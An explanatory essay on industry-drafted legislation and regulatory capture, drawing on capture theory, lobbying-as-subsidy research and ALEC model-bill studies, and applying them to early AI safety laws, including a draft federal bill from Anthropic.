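# Industry-drafted AI legislation and the risk of capture in early safety rules

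## What does it mean for a company to draft a law, and when is that capture?

Industry-drafted legislation is law some or all of whose wording came from a business it affects. The business may write an entire bill and give it to a lawmaker, or change a few words in someone else's bill. The practice is legal and familiar in the United States. It has now reached artificial intelligence, where legislatures are passing their first safety laws and the companies that sell the technology have much of the expertise. Critics often call the practice regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has shaped in its own favor the rules that should restrain it. They are sometimes right, but authorship alone doesn't show capture, because a company can write all of a good law or ruin a law without writing any of it.

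In a well-documented example from banking, the House of Representatives passed a bill in October 2013 to roll back a rule in the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms that kept banks from using insured deposits to trade in many derivatives. Citigroup lobbyists had offered lawmakers a draft, which Mother Jones was the first to publish, in *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013). According to NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013), 70 of the 85 lines in the final House bill reflected the bank's recommendations. Two paragraphs matched the bank's draft almost word for word, except that lawmakers had made two words plural. Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat who had voted for the bill in committee, said nobody had told him where the language came from, and he voted against it on the floor.

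### From idea to statute

Anyone may draft a federal bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2019), members' staff nearly always take their drafts to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers put a policy into statutory language. The office works confidentially for members and committees and, according to its own *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel*, does not serve the public directly. A company therefore needs a willing member to take its draft to the office and introduce the bill. Once the draft has been through the office, the text of the bill need not show that it came from a company. House rules let a sponsor add "by request" to acknowledge that someone else wanted the bill introduced, but the sponsor decides whether to do so.

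A House member introduces a bill by signing it and dropping it into the "hopper", a box at the clerk's desk. The Speaker refers it to one or more committees, which may hold hearings and propose amendments. If it gets through committee, the full House votes. The Senate must then agree to identical text before the president signs or vetoes it. State legislatures follow much the same process, with a governor in the president's role. Between 1973 and 2018, the House passed an average of about 14 per cent of the bills and resolutions introduced there.

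A company can join in almost anywhere along this route. The fullest contribution is a model bill, which is statutory text that an outside group offers to legislators, often in several states at once. *Ghostwriting the Government*, in Harvard Political Review, notes that when legislators introduce such text, the bill carries no attribution to the group behind it. A policy framework is looser, setting out what a law should do, and someone turns it into bill text later, typically when a legislator's office asks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went from framework to bill text in 2026, although the reports describe it pitching its draft rather than answering a request. Its spokesperson said the bill represented proposals that the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

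Once a bill exists, a company can send line edits, usually as a "redline", a marked copy that shows each insertion and deletion. The edits can be as small as one word; Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, told NHPR that sometimes the aim is to insert a "not". Technical advice looks even more modest, as when an engineer tells a legislator's aide whether a proposed computing threshold would cover a particular model. But there is no sharp line between advice and drafting. Federal agencies give Congress similar help, and ACUS, the government body that studies administrative procedure, describes a range from oral feedback to redlined text. Testimony is the easiest contribution for outsiders to see because witnesses usually give it to committees in public, while lobbyists have no duty to disclose the drafts they hand over.

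Outside drafting is too common to treat as a scandal in itself. *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015) cites a survey in which congressional staff attributed 34 per cent of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and 25 per cent to the White House and agencies. Those figures are staff perceptions and do not separate companies from charities or academics. An earlier case study of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Nourse and Schacter, 2002) found that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters write the laws, rather than elected representatives. Sitaraman, a law professor who had been senior counsel to a senator, thinks it more accurate to call members of Congress decision-makers than drafters. Allard defends his trade on similar grounds, arguing that the member who proposes a text has to answer for it, wherever it came from. That argument is weaker when members vote without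 knowing who wrote the text, as Kildee did.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). "As a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry," he wrote, and mainly serves that industry. He started from the fact that governments can coerce people and firms cannot. An industry might want the state to use this power in four ways: to pay it subsidies, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), or to fix prices. Stigler expected established firms to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

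One of his examples was trucking. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. That difference is hard to explain as a way to limit road damage.

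Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have associated the article with the idea ever since. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's method is also a problem. He thought analysts should infer a law's purpose from who gained, but practically every regulation benefits someone, so a researcher using this method will almost always find a winner.

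Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. By their definition, capture has happened, or is under way, when a law or the way officials apply it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging it should therefore do three things:

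1. State a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that other people could show it to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss think neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to prove capture. They accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the more common mistake.

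The test is hard to apply to a new statute. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested judging the public interest by the laws Congress has passed and asking whether policy has since drifted from their intent. That works for an agency, but not when the complaint is that a company shaped the statute itself. The public interest then has to be defined another way, such as by estimating the harms a law would prevent and the costs it would impose. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, found little agreement on what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. Their 17 interviews with AI policy experts produced 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and no other goal came up in more than seven, so harm prevention is a reasonable starting point, at least for a safety law.

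Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence has made a rule worse but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, put this as simple arithmetic. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Capture is strong when

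B − K − C < η

and weak when C is small enough to leave the net benefit above η. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and η is zero. Capture that destroys 25 leaves a rule worth 15, which a legislature should repair. Capture that destroys 50 leaves a rule that does net harm.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on AI and legal change, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, every successful lobbying campaign is capture, including one by a patients' group. Wei and colleagues say that companies bring knowledge policymakers need, and they count the companies' influence as capture only if it produces an outcome against the public interest. Most of the people they interviewed in early 2024 did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many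 worried about how much influence the industry had. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

Bribery is a crime even when the resulting law is harmless, whereas capture can happen without anyone breaking a law or taking a payment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process need not be corrupt. Sometimes a legislator and a company want the same thing. Political scientists call the company's help in such cases a legislative subsidy, meaning free information and labour for someone who already shares the goal. If the goal is a good one, this help is not capture.

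### Three invented cases

Imagine that a state senator's staff have decided to make AI developers report serious safety incidents within 15 days. A company sends them a more clearly worded version of the same requirement, and the senator introduces it word for word. Text-comparison software would find a perfect match, but the company has not changed the policy, so there is no capture on Carpenter and Moss's test. The answer changes if the company's version defines "incident" to exclude near misses and the staff would otherwise have included them. Capture depends on how the law that passed differs from the one that would have passed without the company, and earlier drafts are the best evidence of that difference.

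The next example is a strict rule that covers every frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Statutes usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. The rule requires each developer to hire an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests its models or checks its safety practices, at a cost of $5 million a year. The largest companies proposed the rule and can easily pay, but a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend a quarter of it on the evaluator.

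The evaluations might prevent harm worth far more than the lost competition, so a critic cannot infer motive just from who benefits, as Stigler's method would. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour big firms, as when established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. To call the hypothetical rule captured, a critic would need further evidence, such as proof that the large companies had blocked a cheaper, equally effective evaluation to keep rivals out.

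Only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition. One expert said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions. Another said developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not commercialised their products successfully, an argument that was reasonable in early 2024 but is weak now.

In the last case, a weak rule replaces a stronger one. Suppose a state already requires independent evaluators to test frontier models before release, and companies persuade Congress to pass a law that only obliges developers to publish a safety plan. The law includes a preemption clause, which overrides state laws on the same subject, so the state's testing requirement no longer applies. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which the industry gets less regulation than the public interest calls for, whereas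 Stigler had worried about too much regulation. They give a real precedent from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

If testing did protect the public, and the companies pushed for the federal law to get rid of it, the invented case meets every condition for capture. To decide whether capture is strong or weak, Carpenter and Moss compare a captured rule with a world without that rule. Without the federal law, the state's testing requirement would still be in force, so the federal law can be a case of strong capture even though a published plan is better than nothing. If the state measure were only a bill, a critic would first have to show that it was likely to pass.

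Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that rules would be too weak or missing altogether. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the company's federal draft on the same grounds and thought it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

The worry is old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would help protect the railroads against hostile legislation. Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, caution that it records the prediction of one lawyer with a stake in the matter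 and does not prove how the commission behaved.

### Why the first law matters more than later ones

A first-generation law is the first statute to regulate a technology, and it arrives before there is a settled regulator or body of practice. Later drafters tend to reuse its wording, because a definition that has already survived one legislature is an attractive starting point. Anthropic's federal draft would let the government block a model only over a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Those figures mirror California's AI laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. These are catastrophic-risk thresholds, the scale of harm required before a law's strongest duties or powers apply. If the first legislature sets one badly, others may copy the mistake.

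Companies also hire compliance staff, write procedures and sign contracts to fit the first law, so replacing it, even with a better one, means paying again. The economist W. Kip Viscusi saw something similar with American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, which he attributed to the cost of compliance now keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think he diagnosed capture too quickly, since inertia or broad public support could also keep a rule in place.

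A law is also hard to repeal. Opponents need a new majority in both chambers and a president willing to sign, and a Senate minority can usually hold up a bill by filibuster, which means refusing to let debate end. An amending bill has to be introduced like any other, and it lapses if that Congress ends before passing it. These hurdles protect good provisions as well as bad ones, including good ones that a company wrote.

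A legislature can make a statute easier to correct by giving an agency rulemaking authority, the power to write and update binding detail under the statute. Without that authority, if the first drafter's threshold proves too high, it stays in place until the legislature votes to change it. An agency with rulemaking authority must still stay within the statute's text, and Carpenter and Moss think it plausible that once a statute favours an industry, other groups will find it exceedingly hard to move its administration back towards the public interest.

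## Why do legislators accept text and help from companies?

Legislators accept help from companies mostly because they want to do more than their time and staff allow. In 2009, the average House member employed 16 people and the average senator 43 (Ellis and Groll, *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, 2018). Those employees have to cover every subject that comes to a vote, and companies offer help that is ready to use. Lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech once gave talking points to 42 House members, half from each party, who put them into the Congressional Record with few or no changes.

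Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that most lobbying subsidizes the work of legislators who are already allies, rather than buying support or changing minds. On this account, Genentech may have been helping these members do what they already wanted to do. The help can include political intelligence, such as a tally of likely votes. To an ally, a company offering bill text is something like an extra staff member who knows the subject.

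### Why lobby a friend?

Hall and Deardorff wanted to explain what interest groups get for the money they spend on lobbying. In a 1963 study of business influence on American trade policy, Bauer, Pool and Dexter found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on the legislators whose views they least needed to change, and acted as "service bureaus" for them. The researchers concluded that people greatly overrated the power of lobbyists. Later researchers kept finding the same pattern, yet by 2006 interest groups were spending more than a billion dollars a year on lobbying Congress, more than they spent on congressional campaigns.

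Exchange theories treat lobbying as a trade, typically of campaign contributions for votes. Such a trade is hard to enforce, because either side can break the deal after getting what it wanted. The prices also look implausibly low. A careful study of farm bills put the extra contributions behind a vote at $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990, and Hall and Deardorff note that even people with little money could occasionally afford a vote at such prices. Exchange theories also don't explain why legislators give so much time to think tanks and charities that have no money to offer. And if lobbyists were buying votes, they should spend their money on undecided members, who might otherwise vote against them.

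In persuasion theories, a lobbyist uses private information about voters' opinions or a policy's effects to change a legislator's mind. Legislators have reason to doubt this information because the lobbyist may benefit from misleading them. These theories, too, predict that lobbyists will give most of their attention to undecided legislators. Austen-Smith and Wright tried to defend the theory in 1994 by arguing that lobbyists visit allies to counteract the other side's persuasion, but their model predicts this only for weak allies, and lobbyists concentrate on strong ones.

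Hall and Deardorff add that a legislator can usually learn enough to vote yes or no from colleagues, party leaders, committee reports and the local press. A legislator who wants to write or amend a bill needs far more knowledge, which would explain why lobbyists also produce long analyses and detailed proposals.

### Help as a larger budget

The theory rests on five assumptions about legislators and lobbyists:

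1. A legislator who wants to influence policy has to work at it, for example by writing bills, negotiating or building a coalition. Voting is the main activity that takes little effort.
2. Time, staff and information are scarce, even for committee chairs.
3. Legislators care about several policies at once.
4. They care about some of those policies more than others.
5. Lobbyists are specialists, with more time and expertise for their few issues than a legislator can spare.

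Hall and Deardorff put these assumptions into a diagram from introductory economics. The horizontal axis measures a legislator's progress on issue A, the lobbyist's issue, and the vertical axis measures progress on everything else. Progress might mean improving a bill, raising its chance of passing or delaying a bad one. A downward-sloping budget line shows the combinations the office can achieve with its present resources, so more progress on A means less on other issues. The legislator picks the point on the line that best suits their own and their constituents' priorities.

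A lobbyist might summarise research, count likely votes, warn of a procedural trap or draft an amendment, so that a legislator's office can get more done with the hours it has. Unlike vote-buying and persuasion, this kind of subsidy works without changing the legislator's priorities.

The line can move in two ways. With a simple grant, the lobbyist gives the same help regardless of what the legislator does. For example, the lobbyist might supply material for a speech the legislator had already decided to make, and the office can use the hours it saves on anything. With a matching grant, the amount of help depends on how much work the legislator puts into issue A. A lobbyist who brings a good idea for an amendment, for instance, needs an aide to work out the details and a member to find support for it. Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is closer to real lobbying, because only the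 legislator can introduce the bill and only the legislator has standing with colleagues.

A worked example shows how much the difference matters. The numbers and the simplified formula are an illustration and do not come from Hall and Deardorff's article. Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours, each hour produces one unit of progress on any issue, and the legislator wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

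U = Pa^a × Po^(1−a)

Pa is progress on issue A, Po is progress on other issues, and a is the weight the legislator gives to A. Under this formula, the legislator always spends the fraction a of the available hours on A. With 100 hours available, a mildly interested ally with a = 0.25 spends 25 hours on A and 75 on other issues.

| Help from the lobbyist | Weight on A | Progress on A | Progress on other issues |
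|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 25 | 75 |
| Simple grant of 25 hours | 0.25 | 31.25 | 93.75 |
| One-for-one match, costing 25 hours | 0.25 | 50 | 75 |
| None | 0.75 | 75 | 25 |
| Simple grant of 25 hours | 0.75 | 93.75 | 31.25 |

A simple grant of 25 hours gives the mildly interested ally 125 hours in effect, but three quarters of the extra time goes to other issues, so A gains only 6.25 hours. Under the match, the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends on A. The lobbyist still gives 25 hours, but all of them go to A. A simple grant of 25 hours to the committed ally, with a = 0.75, adds 18.75 hours to A, three times as much as the same grant to the mildly interested ally.

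Hall and Deardorff's own formula is more general. It includes a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a legislator gives up progress on one issue for progress on another. Let s be the share of effort that already goes to A. If every hour is equally productive, a small simple grant adds s hours to A for each hour the lobbyist gives, and a small matching grant adds

s + σ(1 − s)

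The match is always better for the lobbyist. In the example, σ is 1, so the match did not change the hours spent on other issues. If σ is above 1, the match leads the legislator to take hours away from other issues, for instance by telling an aide to drop everything and work with the lobbyist.

Hall and Deardorff derive their claim that lobbyists favour the strongest allies from the simple grant, although they find matching more realistic. When σ is 1, a matched hour adds a full hour to A whichever ally receives it, so the lobbyist gains nothing by favouring the strong ally. But a lobbyist who offers everyone the same one-for-one match will still spend 75 hours on the strong ally and 25 on the other, because the strong ally does more work to match. That would produce the observed pattern for a slightly different reason.

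### What the theory predicts

In their eleven hypotheses, Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will help allies, and the strongest allies most. Lobbyists should leave opponents alone, because they cannot take working hours away from a hostile office, and should seldom help uncommitted members, who might waste the help. Lobbying should make allies work harder on the issue, especially the most committed ones, but should not change how active other legislators are. Among equally committed allies, lobbyists should prefer those who get more done with the same help, such as committee chairs and party leaders. Public-interest groups should also get access and have an effect, even without money for campaigns, because they too can supply research and labour.

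If this is right, a company with a model bill will look for a legislator who already wants a law on the subject, ideally one who runs the relevant committee. The legislator may well contact the company first. They have no bargain to enforce, and the lobbyist has little reason to mislead a legislator who has exactly the same goal.

Hall and Deardorff do expect lobbyists to try to change minds when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Even then, a lobbyist can give a friendly member a list of undecided legislators and let the member persuade them. AI companies also spend on election campaigns, but in Hall and Deardorff's theory a contribution mainly helps a lobbyist get a return call from a legislator who already agrees, and the lobbyist uses the call to offer help.

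### When both sides plan ahead

In Hall and Deardorff's model the lobbyist gives and the legislator makes the best use of the gift. Ellis and Groll allow for more calculation on both sides. Their policymaker doesn't know whether a reform is a good idea and can pay to investigate, while the lobby wants the reform in any case. Passing the reform costs the policymaker c, and making the right choice is worth α. The policymaker will go ahead only if the probability that reform is right is at least

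1/2 + c/(2α)

If passing the reform costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth, that threshold is 60 per cent.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the policymaker has a budget of 10, an investigation costs 6 and passing the reform costs 8. The policymaker can afford either but not both. But if the investigation favours the reform, the lobby will make up the missing 4, as long as the reform is worth at least that much to it. Expecting this help gives the policymaker an extra reason to investigate. Ellis and Groll show that a policymaker who is short of resources will investigate in a wider range of cases than one who can pay for everything.

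It can also have the opposite effect. If the policymaker already leans towards the reform, further study could only hurt the lobby's chances, so the lobby may deliberately use up its budget on a study that is unlikely to change anyone's mind. The lobby then has nothing left to help pay for passage, so the policymaker can't afford a second study and passes the reform on existing beliefs. The 2018 draft calls this the commitment motive, along with three others it names as persuasion, insurance against an unfavourable finding, and replacing the policymaker's research with the lobby's own. The published version, *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), counts five motives and still concludes that either side can gain an advantage from being short of resources.

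The model has one lobby and one policymaker, so no rival group can offer a better study. It still shows that a lobby may prefer that a friendly legislator not examine the issue too closely.

### Does lobbying work this way?

Hall and Kristina Miler tested the subsidy theory in *What Happens After the Alarm?* (2008) by studying a fight over air pollution. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter limits on smog and soot, and industry groups asked Congress to resist. In interviews, Hall and Miler asked 15 of the main lobbyists on the two sides how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee or their staff. They then counted the arguments each member made for or against the rule in hearings and letters to the agency.

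Hall and Miler sorted members into allies and opponents using private files that the health and environmental groups had compiled more than a month before the lobbying began. The timing matters because months of lobbying might have changed members' positions. Industry lobbyists contacted allies over three times as often as uncommitted members, and almost six times as often as opponents. The health and environmental lobbyists also favoured their own allies, though less heavily.

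Lobbyists' help seems to have led legislators to do more work. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical supporter of the rule would make about one argument for it with no contact from friendly lobbyists, and almost four after 30 contacts. For industry's allies, 30 contacts raised the expected number from 2.5 to about four, and 80 contacts added ten. Industry's campaign contributions had no detectable effect on how hard its allies worked, and didn't make its opponents argue less. In the interviews, lobbyists described drafting questions for hearings, and one recalled "panic calls" from young staffers who needed something for their member to ask.

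The study is good evidence for the theory, but it covers one unusually prominent dispute and a small committee, and it relies on lobbyists' estimates of their own contacts. Lobbyists may also have gone to the members they expected to be active anyway, though Hall and Miler tested for that and found no sign that it explained the results. The study also measured arguments about an agency's rule, and drafting a statute may work differently.

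Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, doubts that looking at whom lobbyists visit can show whether lobbying is an exchange or a subsidy. A legislator may look like a natural ally because of decades of earlier lobbying. A company and a legislator can also agree on a policy but disagree about how urgent it is, in which case the company might pay the legislator for their time, an exchange that would look just like a subsidy.

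Foster therefore compares companies instead of legislators. If lobbying is mainly about credible information, a company with a stake in two industries should lobby more, because legislators can believe it when it weighs the interests of one against the other. If lobbying is mainly exchange, that company should lobby less, because its losses in one industry partly offset its gains in the other. Using data on North American firms from 1999 to 2020, Foster found that firms whose businesses shared political issues spent more on lobbying and were likelier to lobby at all. (The draft's abstract gives the result the wrong way round.)

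Foster also counts this against the subsidy theory, since Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can trust an ally's information. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because Foster derives predictions from an information model and an exchange model but not from a subsidy model. A firm whose divisions care about the same issues may also lobby more simply because one lobbyist can serve them all.

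The most recent test, *Protection by Covariance* (Serlin and You, 2026), concerns what legislators do with the time they save. It treats lobbying as a simple grant whose benefits should spill over. Help from carmakers makes a legislator more effective, which should also benefit other industries in the same district. American foundries fit this pattern. Between 2008 and 2016 they had only 201 recorded lobbying connections with members of Congress, against more than 10,000 for motor vehicle manufacturers, yet in 2016 they were protected by higher tariffs than two thirds of industries. Carmakers buy metal castings and would gain from cheap imports, so a legislator who simply did what carmakers wanted would have opposed those tariffs.

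Serlin and You studied manufacturing from 1989 to 2016 and found that industries received higher tariffs when they shared districts with large industries that had strong reasons to lobby. Moving from a low to a high value on their measure of these neighbours was associated with a tariff increase equal to 17 or 24 per cent of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs. Tariffs also rose gradually for industries that gained influential neighbours when states redrew district boundaries, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

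The spillovers suggest that legislators spend some of the saved time on others, as in the simple-grant rows of the table. Hall and Deardorff regard the size of this effect as both an ethical and an empirical question, because it determines whether a company's help leaves more or less time for everyone else. The trade evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the others who benefited were industries, and consumers paid for the tariffs.

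### Where capture can enter

The theory depends on the legislator and the lobbyist wanting the same thing, and on the legislator being able to tell whether they do. Hall and Deardorff think that is seldom difficult, because most groups have stated their positions in testimony, reports and press releases, and a lobbyist caught lying may never get another meeting. Their argument is convincing for a bill's general aim but much less so for the wording of each clause. They concede that allies' purposes can diverge in "the particulars of lawmaking", where misleading advice becomes a problem again.

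In a hypothetical case, a state senator and a company that already publishes a safety plan both want every frontier developer to publish one. The company offers a draft bill. A sentence near the end provides that a developer who follows its own plan has met its duty of care, which would make it harder for injured people to sue. The company's lawyers have studied that sentence closely, but the senator's staff, who were interested in the plans, have not. The company hasn't lied about its aim, and the senator hasn't changed position. But if the sentence leaves the public worse protected and the company included it for that purpose, it meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

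A busy office has little reason to check every clause of a company's draft. If the draft saved the staff 25 hours of writing and a full check took 20, checking would use up most of the time saved. A two-hour read to confirm that the bill does roughly what the senator wants would leave 23 hours for other work. The offices with the least policy capacity gain the most from outside text and are the least able to check it. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez has linked the use of model bills in state legislatures to the same lack of capacity.

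A bill that a company promotes can serve both a public aim and the company's profits, as Merck's campaign for its vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer shows. In a case study that Ellis and Groll cite, Merck supplied research, drafted legislation and organised women legislators and doctors. Within a year, 24 states had bills to make the vaccine mandatory for teenage girls. A legislator could want to prevent cancer, as the vaccine did, and still ask whether a mandate was the best way to do it. Policymakers admitted that they had relied mostly on Merck's efforts and resources. The company with the most to gain from a mandate had therefore done much of the work on it, though that doesn't show that the mandate was a bad policy.

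Subsidies can distort lawmaking even when every clause is sound. If an aide spends a week on a company's bill, the office drops something else, probably an item far down its list. Hall and Deardorff point out that nobody may ever know what it was. The legislator feels grateful rather than pressured, and can honestly say that the lobbyist only helped. Groups that can afford lobbyists also get more of the legislature's attention than groups that can't. This is unequal representation, but it is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if it also pulls policy away from the public interest.

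Public-interest groups, such as safety charities, can give a legislator a model bill as easily as companies can. Hall and Deardorff cite research suggesting that these groups have their own advantage, a reputation for accurate research. In the clean-air dispute, lobbying by health and environmental groups clearly made their allies more active, but industry lobbyists had about twice as many contacts with committee members. Only one member heard from the health and environmental groups more than 30 times, while nine heard from industry at least that often.

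## How often does company-written text become law, and where does it spread?

Model bills written by business groups make up a small share of American state legislation, but they pass about as often as other bills. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business group with all state bills introduced or passed from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the proposals, about 0.8 per cent of the total. Of these, 1,573 became law, which is about 80 a year and about 0.7 per cent of all new laws.

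The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. The best-documented company draft of AI legislation came from Workday, which sells personnel software. Bills in six states closely matched the draft's wording in early 2024, though none is known to have become law.

### How researchers trace wording

Text reuse is wording that two documents share, and researchers measure it by computer to work out where a bill's language came from. A simple measure called cosine similarity treats each document as a list of word counts. If A and B are the two lists, the score is

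cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for length. Documents with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and documents with no words in common score 0. The method ignores word order and gives legally decisive words no extra weight, so "The employer may use the tool" and "the employer may not use the tool" score 0.94.

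Text alignment methods take word order into account. The software looks for the stretch where two texts match best, adding points for each matching word and subtracting them for each gap or substitution. This helps when a legislator has pasted one company paragraph into a long bill, because a word count for the entire bill would hide the match. But the score drops if someone rearranges or paraphrases the sentences.

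Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, compared bills sentence by sentence for Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Their score depends on how many characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into another. In its basic form the calculation is

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (characters in both sentences)

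Suppose a 100-character sentence covers any tool that is a "controlling factor" in a decision, and a legislator changes "controlling" to "substantial". The change takes at most 11 deletions and 11 insertions, so the similarity score is at least 1 − 22/200, or 0.89. Pham and colleagues counted 0.8 or more as a match, so their software would treat the two sentences as the same text, though a court might interpret them differently. California legislators made this change in 2024 because they thought it mattered.

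Software can also find matches that mean very little, because legislatures have stock phrases for penalties and effective dates, and two bills may both borrow from an older statute. It can miss bills in which a legislator took a company's idea but kept few of its words. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (2014), quotes Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalling that as a state legislator he took ideas home from ALEC meetings and would "disguise them a little bit". To catch such cases, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used a classifier, software that learns from examples people have sorted, and counted bills that shared either a proposal's language or its underlying concepts. This method finds more of the disguised bills, but it also makes it harder to rule out that two people had the same idea independently.

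People still have to read the bills. Even then, a close match doesn't show who copied whom, or whether the legislator would have written something different without the model bill.

### What the ALEC records show

By 2014, about 2,000 state legislators belonged to ALEC, roughly a third of those in office. They paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Members write the model bills in task forces. According to New York Times reporting that Hertel-Fernandez cites, companies on these task forces sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators preferred. ALEC's senior director of policy said that most of the bills came from outside sources, namely companies and lawyers.

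The companies often stood to gain directly. Private prison firms worked on bills for mandatory minimum sentences, which would fill more cells. When cities began to require paid sick leave, the National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC to distribute a model bill that would let states override those requirements.

Three counts give an idea of how often such bills pass. ALEC published its own count for 2009. The broadest comes from a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY and the Arizona Republic, which covered model bills from companies, trade groups and campaigners of all kinds. Their software compared nearly a million bills with known models and found that legislators had copied more than 10,000 of them almost entirely over eight years.

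| Count | Period | Introduced | Became law | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| USA TODAY and Arizona Republic | Eight years | Over 10,000 | Over 2,100 | About 21% |

ALEC had a reason to count generously in public because it was selling memberships. The newspapers looked for near-complete copies of model bills from any source, while Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin looked for looser borrowing from one group. But all three counts suggest that between one in seven and one in five of the bills become law. None shows how many would have passed without a model to copy.

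To find out which legislatures relied on ALEC most, Hertel-Fernandez used an internal ALEC scorecard for 1995, which listed 231 new laws in 49 states. (Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year.) Virginia led with 21, and the median state had three. He combined the scorecard with a survey from the same year, in which legislators reported how they spent their time and which interest groups supported them most strongly.

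How legislators spent their time made the largest difference. His model predicts 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy relative to campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the most. It predicts eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. It predicts six in the state where business support most outweighed labor support among legislators, and three at the other extreme. He also used an index of professionalism that combines legislators' pay, their resources and session length. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with almost two fewer ALEC laws.

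He found a similar pattern among individual legislators. Across 1,236 legislators in ten states, ALEC models accounted for an average of 15 per cent of the bills each one wrote or sponsored, but the median was only 3 per cent, so some members relied on ALEC very heavily. The predicted share was 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal, while being a Republican added only seven points. Junior members with no committee leadership posts drew on ALEC for about 17 per cent of their bills, compared with 7 per cent for members with three or more posts, who usually have more staff.

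This fits the theory that lobbyists subsidize the work of their allies. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon state representative, called ALEC "a great resource" for a part-time legislator. His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was not in session.

Hertel-Fernandez also argues that scarce resources matter most when legislators already favor business. Among the most conservative legislators, predicted reliance on ALEC was 10 per cent for those with at least three leadership posts and 35 per cent for those with none. But his regressions estimate this extra effect too imprecisely to distinguish it from zero, both for states and for individuals. The evidence is stronger for the separate effects of resources and ideology.

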